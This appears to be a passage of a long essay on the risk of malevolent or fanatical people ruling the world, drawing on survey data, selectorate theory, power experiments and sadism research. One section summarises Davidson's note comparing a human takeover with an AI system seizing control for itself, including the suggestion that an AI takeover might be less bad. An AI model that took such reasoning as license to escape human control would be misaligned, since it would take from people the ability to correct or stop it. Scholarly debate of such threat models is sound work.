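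Combining the questions lowered the share considerably. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three criteria. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, because only 13% of participants passed the checks. None of the samples was representative. About 39% of the Americans recruited through one website were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those recruited through another. The lower figure is much closer to the national one.

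Even a consistent answer is weak evidence of an intention. Someone rushing through a paid survey may just be expressing disgust at evil people. Others may think of hell as a deterrent, or may be affirming God's justice. Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God, and Althaus and his colleagues know of no serious theologian who has called on humans to build a hell. Respondents also didn't have to watch the suffering, pay for it or explain it to a victim's family.

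But these obstacles might not protect anyone from a ruler with very advanced technology. Althaus and his colleagues point out that giving an order to a powerful AI could be as quick and abstract as answering a survey. They compare it to the bombing of Hiroshima, whose pilots probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. The survey therefore gives some reason to think the moral belief needed for such an order is not extremely rare, but it can't show how many people would give one. The belief also doesn't seem to depend on religion, since most people in China and the UK are not religious. It is unclear whether such wishes would survive a final victory.

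The survey also allows a rough comparison between ideology and personality. Agreement with the statement about hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items about fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge are always correct. It correlated at only about 0.17 with a measure of how far people merge their identity with their group. All of these correlations are modest, and the one with sadism is about as strong as some of those with signs of fanaticism.

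### Personality behind the doctrine

People with dark traits may be drawn to fanatical ideologies. Althaus and his colleagues report that research has linked these traits to support for extremism, though they don't say how strong the link is. They suggest that a person who already enjoys cruelty, or feels nothing about it, gains a respectable reason for it from a doctrine in which his victims are evil. An ideology can supply the justifying beliefs that form part of the dark factor, D, and millions of other people will confirm them.

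Leaders also change the doctrines they adopt. Hitler built Nazism from old prejudices, including antisemitism. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung of North Korea each made his own version of Marxism. Narcissism may lead someone to think he has discovered a truth everyone else missed, and his followers' devotion then hides his character from them. If so, some of what the tally counts as ideology came from the leader's personality.

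One way to separate the influence of ideology from that of personality is to compare rulers who professed the same creed. Khrushchev, for example, led the same party as Stalin, but his rule was less deadly. China's Communist Party still honours Mao, but after his death it turned to what Althaus and his colleagues call pragmatic technocracy. These comparisons suggest that one can predict little from a doctrine's name without knowing how fanatically its leaders hold it. They don't prove that personality made the difference, because the successors had also seen the harm their predecessors' policies had done.

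Althaus and his colleagues treat malevolence and fanaticism as separate but overlapping dangers. The worst candidate for world ruler would be both malevolent and fanatical. They think that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have very high levels of dark traits, while many followers do not, and that many malevolent people, such as the serial killer Ted Bundy, have little or no ideology. They worry especially about fanatics because malevolent people's wishes tend to be self-centred. A sadist might agree to leave everyone else alone in return for a galaxy of his own, and some people with dark traits even wish they didn't have them. A fanatic may endorse his hatred on reflection, refuse every offer, and want his rules to hold everywhere.

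### Violence in the name of reason and freedom

Critics object that the focus on zealots understates the danger of confident liberal and technocratic worldviews. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, writing during the Second World War, argued that Enlightenment reason could be reduced to calculation and control, and so become a tool of domination. More concretely, the United States, which presented itself as the defender of freedom, encouraged and assisted the killers of between 500,000 and 1 million Indonesian communists and suspected communists in 1965–66. British officials in India limited famine relief because of their faith in free markets.

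Althaus replied that the Nazis despised the Enlightenment, and that running trains on time is very different from a willingness to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence. He agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the Indonesian killings, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism based on seeing the world as a struggle between good and evil. He thinks liberal governments violate their own principles when they commit such crimes, often in secret, and that a free press and independent courts can later expose them. Althaus thinks this differs from the communist defence that Stalin betrayed their doctrine, because giving one party all power is an explicit aim of Leninism and removes the means of correction. He accepted a warning that liberals should not be complacent about their own capacity for error.

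The reply about institutions is partly persuasive, though exposure came decades too late to help the people killed in Indonesia. The reply about anti-communism creates two problems for the theory. If officials of a democracy can be fanatics while invoking freedom, then the content of an ideology doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is, and one has to judge how its believers hold it. It also becomes tempting to call anyone who supports mass killing for a cause a fanatic after the event, which would make the link between fanaticism and atrocity true by definition.

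## The view that institutions and office matter more than character

Suppose a dictator dies and his generals, who can't agree on one of their own, replace him with a mild country doctor. They expect their usual payments, and if the doctor spends the money on hospitals instead, they can look for somebody who will pay them. If he frees the political prisoners, some will organise against him, and if he resigns, his successor may have him shot as a possible rival. His ministers are too frightened to bring him bad news. Within a few years he may be bribing generals, censoring newspapers and imprisoning opponents, and he could give a sensible reason for every step.

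If nearly anyone in this position would end up ruling much as dictators do, neither the ruler's personality nor his ideology explains much. A violent contest for power might still favour ruthless people, but a gentler winner would have governed similarly. On this view, people who fear tyranny should worry about the office rather than about who wins it.

### Why a ruler with few supporters neglects everyone else

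Selectorate theory gives this argument a precise form. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe any political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition its central committee. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the coalition is roughly a majority of the voters. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or permission to take bribes, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. The theory assumes that leaders want to keep office and control as much money as possible, but not that they are cruel.

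A ruler of a million people with $100 million a year to spend could use it to supply everyone with clean water, worth $300 a year to each person. If he needs only 100 supporters to stay in power, he could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would all prefer. If he needs 500,000 supporters, the same money comes to $200 each, so they would prefer the water. Supporters prefer the water once he needs more than about 333,000 of them. The water is worth three times what it costs, but a ruler who needs only 100 supporters risks losing power by providing it.

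Most rulers provide both public and private goods. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Political Life Cycles*, construct examples in which a supporter who receives g public goods and z private goods gets a benefit of √g + √z. If a unit of public goods costs p and there are W supporters, the ruler spends pg + Wz. Leaving aside the danger of a revolt, he pleases his supporters most cheaply when an extra dollar spent on either kind of good is worth the same to them, which happens when √g/√z = W/p. Public goods then make up W/(W + p) of his spending. If p is 10,000, a ruler with 100 supporters spends 1% on public goods, one with 10,000 supporters spends half, and one with a million supporters spends 99%.

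The larger the selectorate, the less a ruler has to pay each supporter to stay loyal. In the water example, a rival could offer the 100 supporters the whole $100 million, $1 million each, for helping him into power. But he would then choose his own coalition, and if he can pick any 100 people from a selectorate of 100,000, each defector has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his place. Suppose everyone expects either man to rule for ten years, and expects the rival to pay the present ruler's rates after the first year. About $100,000 a year is then enough to keep each supporter loyal, which costs the ruler $10 million a year and leaves him $90 million. With a selectorate of only 200, a defector would have an even chance of keeping his place, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about $182,000 a year.

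The spare $90 million is a problem for the claim that character doesn't matter. A kind ruler could pay his friends their $10 million and use the rest to bring water to 900,000 people. The online entry *selectorate theory* lists five rules from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular version of the theory, and one is that a ruler must not take his friends' money and give it to the masses. He wouldn't be breaking that rule, because the $90 million isn't theirs. The theory predicts that a ruler won't do this, because it assumes that he wants to keep as much as he can.

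The same person can rule very differently in different offices. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where ministers needed the support of an elected parliament. He personally owned the Congo and depended mainly on a private army, the Force Publique, to rule it. His agents there mutilated workers. Racism may explain part of the difference, since he was unlikely to treat Belgians as he treated Africans. The comparison also doesn't show how a kinder man would have ruled the Congo.

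Selectorate theory explains bribery, neglect and the repression of opponents well. It explains the Holocaust less well, because most of the victims did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

### How a dictator escapes his allies

A dictator's allies can also restrain him by threatening to overthrow him. The political scientist Milan Svolik explained in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) why this threat often fails. The allies want to stop the dictator from taking more than his agreed share of power, but they can't see everything he does, and they may be killed if a coup fails. They will therefore tolerate a small or ambiguous step, such as the replacement of one commander. Each step that succeeds makes the dictator a little stronger and a later coup a little less likely to work. Many dictators fall during this stage, but one who survives long enough may become so strong that his allies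 can no longer credibly threaten him.

Stalin's rise in the 1920s fits Svolik's account well, since none of his moves alarmed all of his colleagues at once. Even a decent dictator would have a motive to gain power this way, because allies who can remove him might also kill him. But he might be slower to take the risk, or stop once he felt safe, so character can still matter somewhat under this account.

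Purges can also be strategic. Melnick and his co-authors assume that a new leader accepts support from anyone who offers it, gradually learns whom he trusts, and then replaces the others. Kim Jong-un of North Korea removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power. Fidel Castro replaced six of his 21 original ministers by the end of 1960, and had several of his closest revolutionary associates executed. In the model, the supporters who remain feel more secure, so they accept smaller rewards and are readier to suppress a revolt. Government therefore gets worse over time without any change in the leader's character. Melnick and his co-authors found such a decline in public goods and freedoms in their data, though it was small compared with the differences between political systems.

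### Whether power corrupts

Office might also change the person who holds it. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Many dictators are cruel, but that alone can't show whether they were cruel before they gained power or became cruel by holding it.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could take 50 extra points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total, or give up 10 points for the followers' benefit. Some leaders had a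 fourth option of taking 150 extra points, in which case the followers lost 180.

The estimated chance that a leader took from his followers was 39% with one follower and three options. It rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both. The experiment assigned power at random, so the leaders with more of it can't have sought it out. But the experiment changed more than power, because the fourth option was also a larger temptation, and when a leader took 50 points from three followers, each lost only 20 points instead of 60.

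The second experiment followed the same people before and after they gained power. It had 240 students, 168 of them leaders. Before the students knew their roles, the researchers asked what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said a leader should take from the followers. Each leader then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. After the first stage, 72 leaders received two more followers, and after the second they also received the more lucrative option. The other 96 continued as before.

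The estimated probability that a leader with growing power would take from his followers in all five rounds rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, though the first rise could be due to chance. In the comparison group, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Among those who had originally rejected taking from followers, 47% of the low-power leaders never took from them in the last two stages, compared with 19% of the high-power leaders. The effect of power was stronger in people with high testosterone. People who scored high on honesty in a personality test behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them against the effect of more power.

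A later experiment reproduced only part of this result. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the procedure of the first Swiss experiment and analysed the choices of 149 leaders at another European university. About 25% of leaders with three options took from their followers, compared with 51% of those with four. The number of followers made no clear difference to what leaders took, although leaders with more followers scored lower on a test of principled moral reasoning. The effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included sessions so small that leaders might have worked out who their followers were.

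Nearly all the difference between 25% and 51% came from leaders who chose the new, more lucrative option. This looks more like a response to a better opportunity than a change of character. An official who has never taken a bribe may be honest, or nobody may have offered him enough. A world ruler who merely responds to opportunities might behave well again if others restored the limits on his power.

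Mead et al. (2018) tested whether power changes personality. They told half of their 206 participants that they would be the "boss" of a group task, with control over their subordinates and the rewards, while the others expected equal control (University of Melbourne, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*). Power increased the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. If real offices have the same effect, a high narcissism score in a sitting president is weak evidence of what he was like before he ran. But leading a laboratory task for an hour is very different from ruling a country for thirty years.

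To separate corruption from selection outside the laboratory, researchers would have to measure malevolent traits in the same people before and after they gained power, and compare them with similar people who narrowly failed to gain it. If selection alone explained the traits of rulers, future rulers would already score high and would change no more than the losers. Winners and losers would instead start out alike and then diverge if corruption were the only cause. Both could happen at once. Studying how rulers behaved after losing power would also help, though many dictators don't live long enough for this.

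Historians studying past tyrants have to rely on letters, early writings and the memories of people who knew them. Hitler and Lenin called for violence before they held power, so power didn't create that part of their outlook.

### When leaders die by chance

Some autocrats have behaved much better than the institutional argument suggests. Althaus and Baumann name Juan Carlos I of Spain, Kemal Atatürk, Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Juan Carlos inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and helped turn Spain into a democracy. Some of these examples are debatable, since Atatürk crushed Kurdish revolts and Lee held opponents without trial. A few selected cases also can't show how much difference leaders usually make.

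Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used a more systematic test. If every ruler did what his position required, replacing one with another should change very little. But countries often replace leaders because of a crisis, which would have changed the country's course anyway. Jones and Olken therefore looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations and had usable figures for 57 deaths. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, and checked whether it had changed more than it usually did in that country.

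Growth changed unusually often after leaders died, for better or worse. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The 29 deaths of autocrats had a clear effect, estimated at 2.1 points, while the 22 deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong where there were no political parties, though this group had only nine deaths, and undetectable where there were some. The effect was somewhat stronger for autocrats who had seized power than for others, but this is weak evidence because each group had only 13 deaths.

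These results count against the claim that almost any dictator would rule in the same way. They also support a weaker form of the institutional view, since leaders seem to matter most where institutions leave them free to act. But a leader's effect on growth need not come from his personality. Deng Xiaoping differed from Mao in economic beliefs and experience as well as temperament. After Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved Mozambique towards multi-party democracy, so the office changed as well as the person holding it.

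The study also offers some evidence on Acton's claim. If long rule corrupted leaders in ways that harmed the economy, growth should have improved more after the deaths of those who had ruled longest, but Jones and Olken found no such pattern.

Identifying which leaders made a difference is much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero, and autocrats were not overrepresented among them. Easterly and Pennings agree with Jones and Olken that leaders' contributions vary more in autocracies, but growth there also varies more for other reasons, which hides the effect of any one ruler. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to his contribution than assuming that all leaders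 were equally good. Jones and Olken's most striking example relies on such averages, comparing growth of 1.7% a year under Mao with 5.9% afterwards.

Growth is also a poor proxy for cruelty, since an economy can grow under a ruler who uses forced labour and shrink under a humane one. The leader with the worst statistically significant effect in Easterly and Pennings is Raoul Cédras of Haiti, whose coup led other countries to impose crippling sanctions, so his score partly measures how foreigners responded to him. Jones and Olken tested whether leaders' deaths changed the level of armed conflict and found no effect, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed an effect. Their conflict data also would not have captured executions or prison camps in peacetime. A more direct test would apply their method to the numbers of political killings and political prisoners.

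### Stalin and Khrushchev

Stalin and Khrushchev led the same party and broadly shared its doctrine, so the Soviet Union allows a more direct comparison of killing under two rulers. According to Soviet records, Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone. Khrushchev did nothing comparable, although he sent tanks to crush the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and his government had soldiers fire on striking workers at Novocherkassk in 1962. Stalin had people shot for much less than trying to remove him from power. When several senior colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he made one of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, ambassador to Mongolia and put another, Georgy Malenkov, in charge of a power station.

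Much had changed by 1953 besides the ruler's character, which is an obvious explanation. The state had already forced the peasants into collective farms, built up heavy industry and won the war. The surviving leaders had spent years in fear of Stalin and did not want to live like that again. They had Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, shot in December 1953, and brought the police under the party's control. The government had begun to empty the camps even before Khrushchev was clearly in charge. Beria, one of Stalin's most brutal subordinates, had proposed the amnesty of March 1953, which released more than a million prisoners. Executions had also fallen steeply after 1938, while Stalin still ruled and the doctrine was the same.

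Khrushchev also depended on other people in a way that Stalin no longer did by the late 1930s. In 1957 most of the party's highest body turned against Khrushchev, and he survived because the larger Central Committee backed him. In 1964 his colleagues removed him and let him retire. Stalin's party had a Central Committee too, but he had most of the members chosen in 1934 arrested and shot, which removed the people who could enforce the party's rules against him. The formal rules were similar under both men, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

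On the night he was removed from power, Khrushchev reportedly told a colleague that nobody could have dreamed of asking Stalin to retire, and he took credit for the change. He deserved some, because he had not killed the people who could vote him out. But those people had begun to protect themselves against another Stalin before Khrushchev had enough power to become one.

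## Whether a world ruler with no rivals would still be cruel

Stalin and Khrushchev both ruled among people who might overthrow them, and Stalin killed many people because he suspected them of wanting to. The ruler of a singleton would have nobody to fear. If rulers are cruel mainly because they have rivals, most of the cruelty would happen during the struggle for world power, and the winner might do little harm afterwards, even if he had betrayed and murdered people to win.

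### Cruelty as a means to an end

Rulers usually hurt people to get something. Secret police torture a prisoner for the names of his friends, a dictator shoots a general who has become too popular, and a colonial company flogs workers who bring in too little rubber. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow wouldn't need the names or fear the general, and if machines did all the work, he wouldn't need the workers either. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, applies this argument to people with dark triad traits. He thinks they often behave badly for instrumental reasons, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and material abundance would have fewer such reasons. Someone who seized power might therefore behave better once he was secure.

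Such a ruler could also satisfy himself with a tiny share of his resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if he kept a thousand for himself, he would be using at most one part in a hundred million of the galaxy. What happened to the rest could depend on his much weaker wishes. Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that most people care at least a little about the welfare of others, including animals. This concern often loses to self-interest now, for example when people buy meat. If technology made meat without suffering just as cheap and tasty, even a weak preference would be enough for people to choose it. A ruler who cared only slightly about his subjects might likewise give them most of the galaxy, since he would have no better use for it.

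This hope seems most reasonable for what Althaus and his colleagues call a "pure conqueror", someone who wants dominion but has no wish to hurt anyone for its own sake. They expect such a person to be willing to reconsider his values. To the critic who had raised the example of Genghis Khan, they argued that a dominant power makes costly wars less likely, citing American dominance from about 1990 to 2015. The critic offered Western colonialism as a counterexample. He also argued that a benevolent ruler's values may change, and that people can keep him benevolent only if they have power of their own to influence him against his will.

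The colonial example shows that a lack of serious rivals isn't enough to prevent cruelty. European armies were often far stronger than the people they conquered, but the colonisers still wanted land and labour. The hopeful view therefore also depends on technology being so good that a ruler gains nothing by taking what other people have.

The ruler would also have to believe that he was safe. *What is malevolence?* lists a deeply paranoid outlook among the features of malignant narcissism, a condition that several writers attribute to dictators. A ruler with this outlook might keep looking for traitors even after defeating his last real enemy.

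Some selfish wishes can't be satisfied with more resources. A narcissistic ruler may want every living person to admire him. He would then have a reason to punish people who refused, even if they were harmless and no matter how rich he was.

Bargaining is another source of hope. Althaus thinks altruists could trade with purely selfish people, for example by giving them resources in exchange for using methods that cause less suffering. But a single ruler who already controls everything doesn't need anyone's resources. Altruists would have to make the bargain while they still had something to offer, and they would need a way to stop the ruler from breaking it after he won. The argument works better for a singleton that several groups create together, if each keeps enough power to enforce the agreement.

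### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Davidson made the remark about secure rulers while considering whether it would be worse for a person or small group to use AI to seize control of the world, or for an AI system to seize control for itself.

He first compares a future AI system with a randomly chosen person, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them during their lives. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Writing in January 2025, he thought the AI models of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He conceded that later systems might be less kind, because developers would train them largely on automated tasks such as programming, where they are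 rewarded for success. If one of those systems took over, it might waste large parts of the future.

Davidson compares the people and AI systems that would seize the world, since typical ones would not. He thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because people know much less about what AI systems will value than about what humans value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values are better on average, at 1, but have a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

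Davidson then weakens this argument by pointing out that whether people seize power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. He also doubts that AI systems will care mainly about things that seem alien to humans.

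A human who seized power would also be worse than average. Davidson expects a self-obsessed person with dark triad traits, and thinks the selection effect could be very strong. The point about secure rulers counts in such a person's favour. But he argues that humans are more likely than an AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no interest in anyone's pain, and developers will try not to reward sadism or vengefulness. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, because a human ruler might make disastrous mistakes, for example in dealing with threats, that a very intelligent AI would avoid. This reason seems weaker than he suggests, because a human could avoid the same mistakes by following an AI's advice.

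Davidson leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his work a rough research note. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, someone who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that the question was a common topic there. He and others had concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average over the possible outcomes.

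People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a human ruler or an AI would be worse. An AI that filled the galaxy with something worthless would destroy almost everything people value, but it might not make anyone suffer. A human ruler is more likely to preserve friendship, music and love, but more likely to want his enemies to suffer. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering may therefore fear the human more, while someone who mainly wants good things to exist may fear the AI more.

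### Wishes that reflection might not remove

The hopeful argument doesn't apply to sadistic or punitive rulers, because they want the suffering itself. At present a sadist risks prison, revenge and the loss of his friends, and he can reach only a few victims. A world ruler would face none of these limits. Abundant resources would also help a cruel ruler. If he used only one in a million of the Milky Way's stars for torture, that would still be 100,000 stars.

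It is unclear how much suffering a sadist would want. *What is malevolence?* leaves open whether powerful sadists would bother to create suffering that they couldn't observe. If they enjoy only what they watch, their attention limits the number of victims, though not how long each victim suffers. A punitive ruler would have no such limit, because he thinks the suffering is good whether or not he sees it. Some psychologists have suggested that sadism may be addictive. If so, a ruler's appetite for cruelty could grow, but this idea seems not to have been tested directly.

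Careful reflection might not lead a ruler to give up such wishes. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking large, irreversible steps. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that two kinds of people might come through it unchanged. Fanatics treat doubt as evil, so they would refuse to reflect in the required way. Some malevolent people approve of their own malevolence and regard empathy as weakness, so more thought might only make them more consistent. Althaus quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked whether some human hearts might be "bad drivers" of the future even after reflection, and gave Stalin as a possible example. He also agrees with Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that there is no reason to assume a head of state with really bad values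 would become nice after growing rich, powerful or even transhuman.

Evidence on whether people approve of their own dark traits is mixed. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2023 study by Sharpe and colleagues, in which people high in these traits disliked them less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint for likeability. Other studies suggest that some people with dark traits don't want to change. A sadistic ruler who disliked his own urges might use future technology to remove them, which would be one of the better outcomes. However, people may dislike these traits partly because they lose friends and jobs over them. A world ruler would not have that problem, so he might be less willing to change than the people in these studies.

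Intelligence and time for thought are not enough to remove the belief that some people should suffer. Thomas Aquinas and Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher, both thought about ethics for most of their lives. Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked, and Edwards thought that the sight of hell's torments would make the saints happier forever. But both men reasoned within a religious tradition and were describing God's justice, so their example doesn't show what they would have concluded with different beliefs about God.

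### Survey answers about making people suffer

Respondents to the 16-question version of the dark factor survey rate their agreement with a statement that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if this meant going to hell with them. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, 6.4% strongly agreed and another 10.3% agreed. *What is malevolence?* takes this as a sign that a worryingly large minority have sadistic preferences towards at least some people.

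There are several reasons for caution. Many respondents probably didn't take the mention of hell literally. Some may have agreed because they were thinking of someone who abused them as a child. The statement doesn't specify how much the victims should suffer or for how long, and the survey's designers put it under a facet of "amoralism" that has more to do with resentment than with sadism. Some people also answer surveys insincerely. If 4% of all respondents had agreed for that reason, the true figure would be about 13%. On the other hand, people have a motive to hide such wishes, and *What is malevolence?* considers under-reporting more likely than over-reporting.

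Answers to another statement in the same survey suggest that many of the 17% who wanted to make some people suffer were expressing grudges. Only about 12% of all respondents disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least 5% must have been in the 17% without denying this discomfort. This sounds more like a desire for revenge on particular people than a general enjoyment of pain. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. In a 2021 German household survey, roughly 12% agreed that they take revenge after suffering a serious wrong.

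A world ruler with grudges would be dangerous, especially if he had made many enemies on the way to power. In the statements about hell and punches, people also have to accept harm to themselves in order to hurt others, whereas he could hurt others without being harmed. But answers about a few hated people are weak evidence of a desire to hurt millions of strangers. The survey about eternal punishment is weak evidence too, because it asked about people whom the respondents considered evil.

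### Everyday sadism in the laboratory

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who scored high on a sadism questionnaire would choose to be cruel. In their first experiment, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs were three live pill bugs, each in a cup labeled with its name. Students who chose to kill them dropped them into a modified coffee grinder and forced down the cover, which made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed.

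About 27% of the students chose to kill bugs and another 27% chose to help kill them. The killers had the highest average sadism scores. After Buckels and colleagues adjusted for dark triad traits, gender and fear of bugs, an increase of one standard deviation in sadism roughly doubled the odds of a crueller choice. The evidence was weaker when they left out gender and fear of bugs, because an association that strong would appear about one time in ten by chance alone.

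The students also rated their feelings afterwards. Among those with high sadism scores, students who had done a bug-killing job reported more pleasure than those who had not, while the choice of job made no difference among those with low scores. This fits the idea that sadists enjoy killing, but the students had chosen their own jobs, so the sadists who killed may already have differed from the other sadists.

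The second experiment, also with 71 students, gave them a chance to hurt what they believed was another person. Each student played a computer game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other with loud noise, at a level from 0 to 10 and for up to five seconds. Both players chose a level before each round, and the opponent always chose 0, so the student had nothing to retaliate for. The program let every student win six of the eight rounds. Thirty-two students could blast the opponent without doing any extra work, while the other 39 first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text.

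| Trait | Correlation with strength of free blasts | Correlation with number of times students worked to blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Buckels and colleagues concluded that among people with dark traits, only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. If this is right, it supports the fear that a sadistic ruler would stay cruel after cruelty had stopped being useful, since the students in the study gained nothing from hurting someone and had to endure boredom to do it. But the conclusion is stronger than the results justify. A sample of 39 students is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.22. When Buckels and colleagues adjusted for the other traits, the effect of sadism was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and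 the reported statistics imply that this analysis included only about 27 of the students.

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, but later studies found related results with other methods. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read short descriptions of people suffering harm. Those with higher scores for everyday sadism were more willing to inflict similar harm, with correlations of 0.37 for emotional harm and 0.44 for harm in general. The correlations with positive feelings about the harm were much lower, at 0.13 and 0.22. *Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?*, a study of 604 people, found that those with higher sadism scores reported more pleasure at the pain of someone who had done wrong. A ruler could therefore be both sadistic and punitive, and he might tell himself that he was only being just.

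More fundamentally, these questionnaires may not measure sadism at all. In 2023, Blötner and Mokros found that scores for the factors underlying short scales of psychopathy and everyday sadism were almost perfectly correlated. *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant* (Blötner, Spormann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, came to the same conclusion. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the follow-up as successful in its entry *The next distinction without a difference*. If the scales can't distinguish callous people from sadists, a high score is little help in working out which kind of person a secure ruler is, and so in predicting what that ruler would do.

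### Suffering as a by-product

A ruler who took no pleasure in cruelty could still cause an enormous amount of suffering, just as farmers can keep hens in cages without hating them. One reader of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argued that technology doesn't generally make people behave better, giving the example of factory farming, which made meat cheaper but its production morally worse. The reader suggested that something similar could happen with AI if the most effective way to make AI systems do what people want involved painful stimuli. Althaus agreed.

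Even a ruler who wanted only to conquer could cause great suffering. Suppose he is curious about history and has his computers simulate billions of civilisations in detail, including their wars and famines. If the simulated people can feel, he has created more misery than any past tyrant, perhaps without ever asking whether they could. With abundant resources, he could easily run kinder simulations, but he would have to care enough to do so.

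Rulers may find it especially easy to overlook victims who are very different from them. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, describes an experiment in which people killed fewer bugs if they saw themselves as more similar to bugs. Rulers might see little similarity between themselves and minds that exist only on a computer, and so feel little sympathy for them.

When suffering is a by-product of a ruler's project, he has no reason to cause more than the project requires. A farmer, for example, gains nothing from extra pain and would accept a painless method that cost the same. A sadistic ruler would try to make his victims suffer more, so he would probably cause far more suffering with the same resources. But a project that spread across the galaxy could involve many more victims than one person's cruelty. If it used every star and a sadist used only one in a million, the sadist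 would have to cause a million times as much suffering per star to match it. Advanced technology might make that possible, so it is hard to say which ruler would cause more suffering in total. Althaus worries mainly about intended cruelty, but he thinks he probably worries more about by-products than most people who work to reduce s-risks.

The two problems need different remedies. Researchers can look for methods that do the same job without suffering, and an indifferent ruler has no reason to refuse one that has no drawbacks for him. Evidence that his simulated people feel pain might also change his mind, if he cares about them a little. A sadist would refuse the painless method and take the same evidence only as confirmation that his victims were really suffering. Trading with him is also much harder, because he wants the suffering itself. With a punitive ruler, one might at least argue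 about who is guilty and how much punishment is enough, unless he considers the argument itself a crime.

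## Are dark traits more common among people who take power?

A cruel world ruler could do enormous harm, so it matters how likely such a person is to take power. If struggles for power favour ruthless people, dark traits should be more common among those who gain power than among everyone else. Testing this requires the base rate, which is the share of the general population that has a given trait.

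### How common the traits are

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of adults who were neither prisoners nor patients and estimated that 4.5% of people are psychopaths (margin of error 1.6% to 7.9%). Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, estimated about 0.55%, or roughly four people in their sample. The table also gives figures reported in *What is malevolence?* for narcissistic personality disorder, which Trull and colleagues calculated in 2010 from a large American survey, and for visitors to the dark factor website.

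| What researchers counted | Whom they studied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, by any instrument | 11,497 adults in 16 samples | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by the Psychopathy Checklist or a version of it | part of the same 16 samples | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, by any other instrument | the rest of the 16 samples | 5.4% |
| Psychopathy, by personality profile | 682 Spanish adults | about 0.55% |
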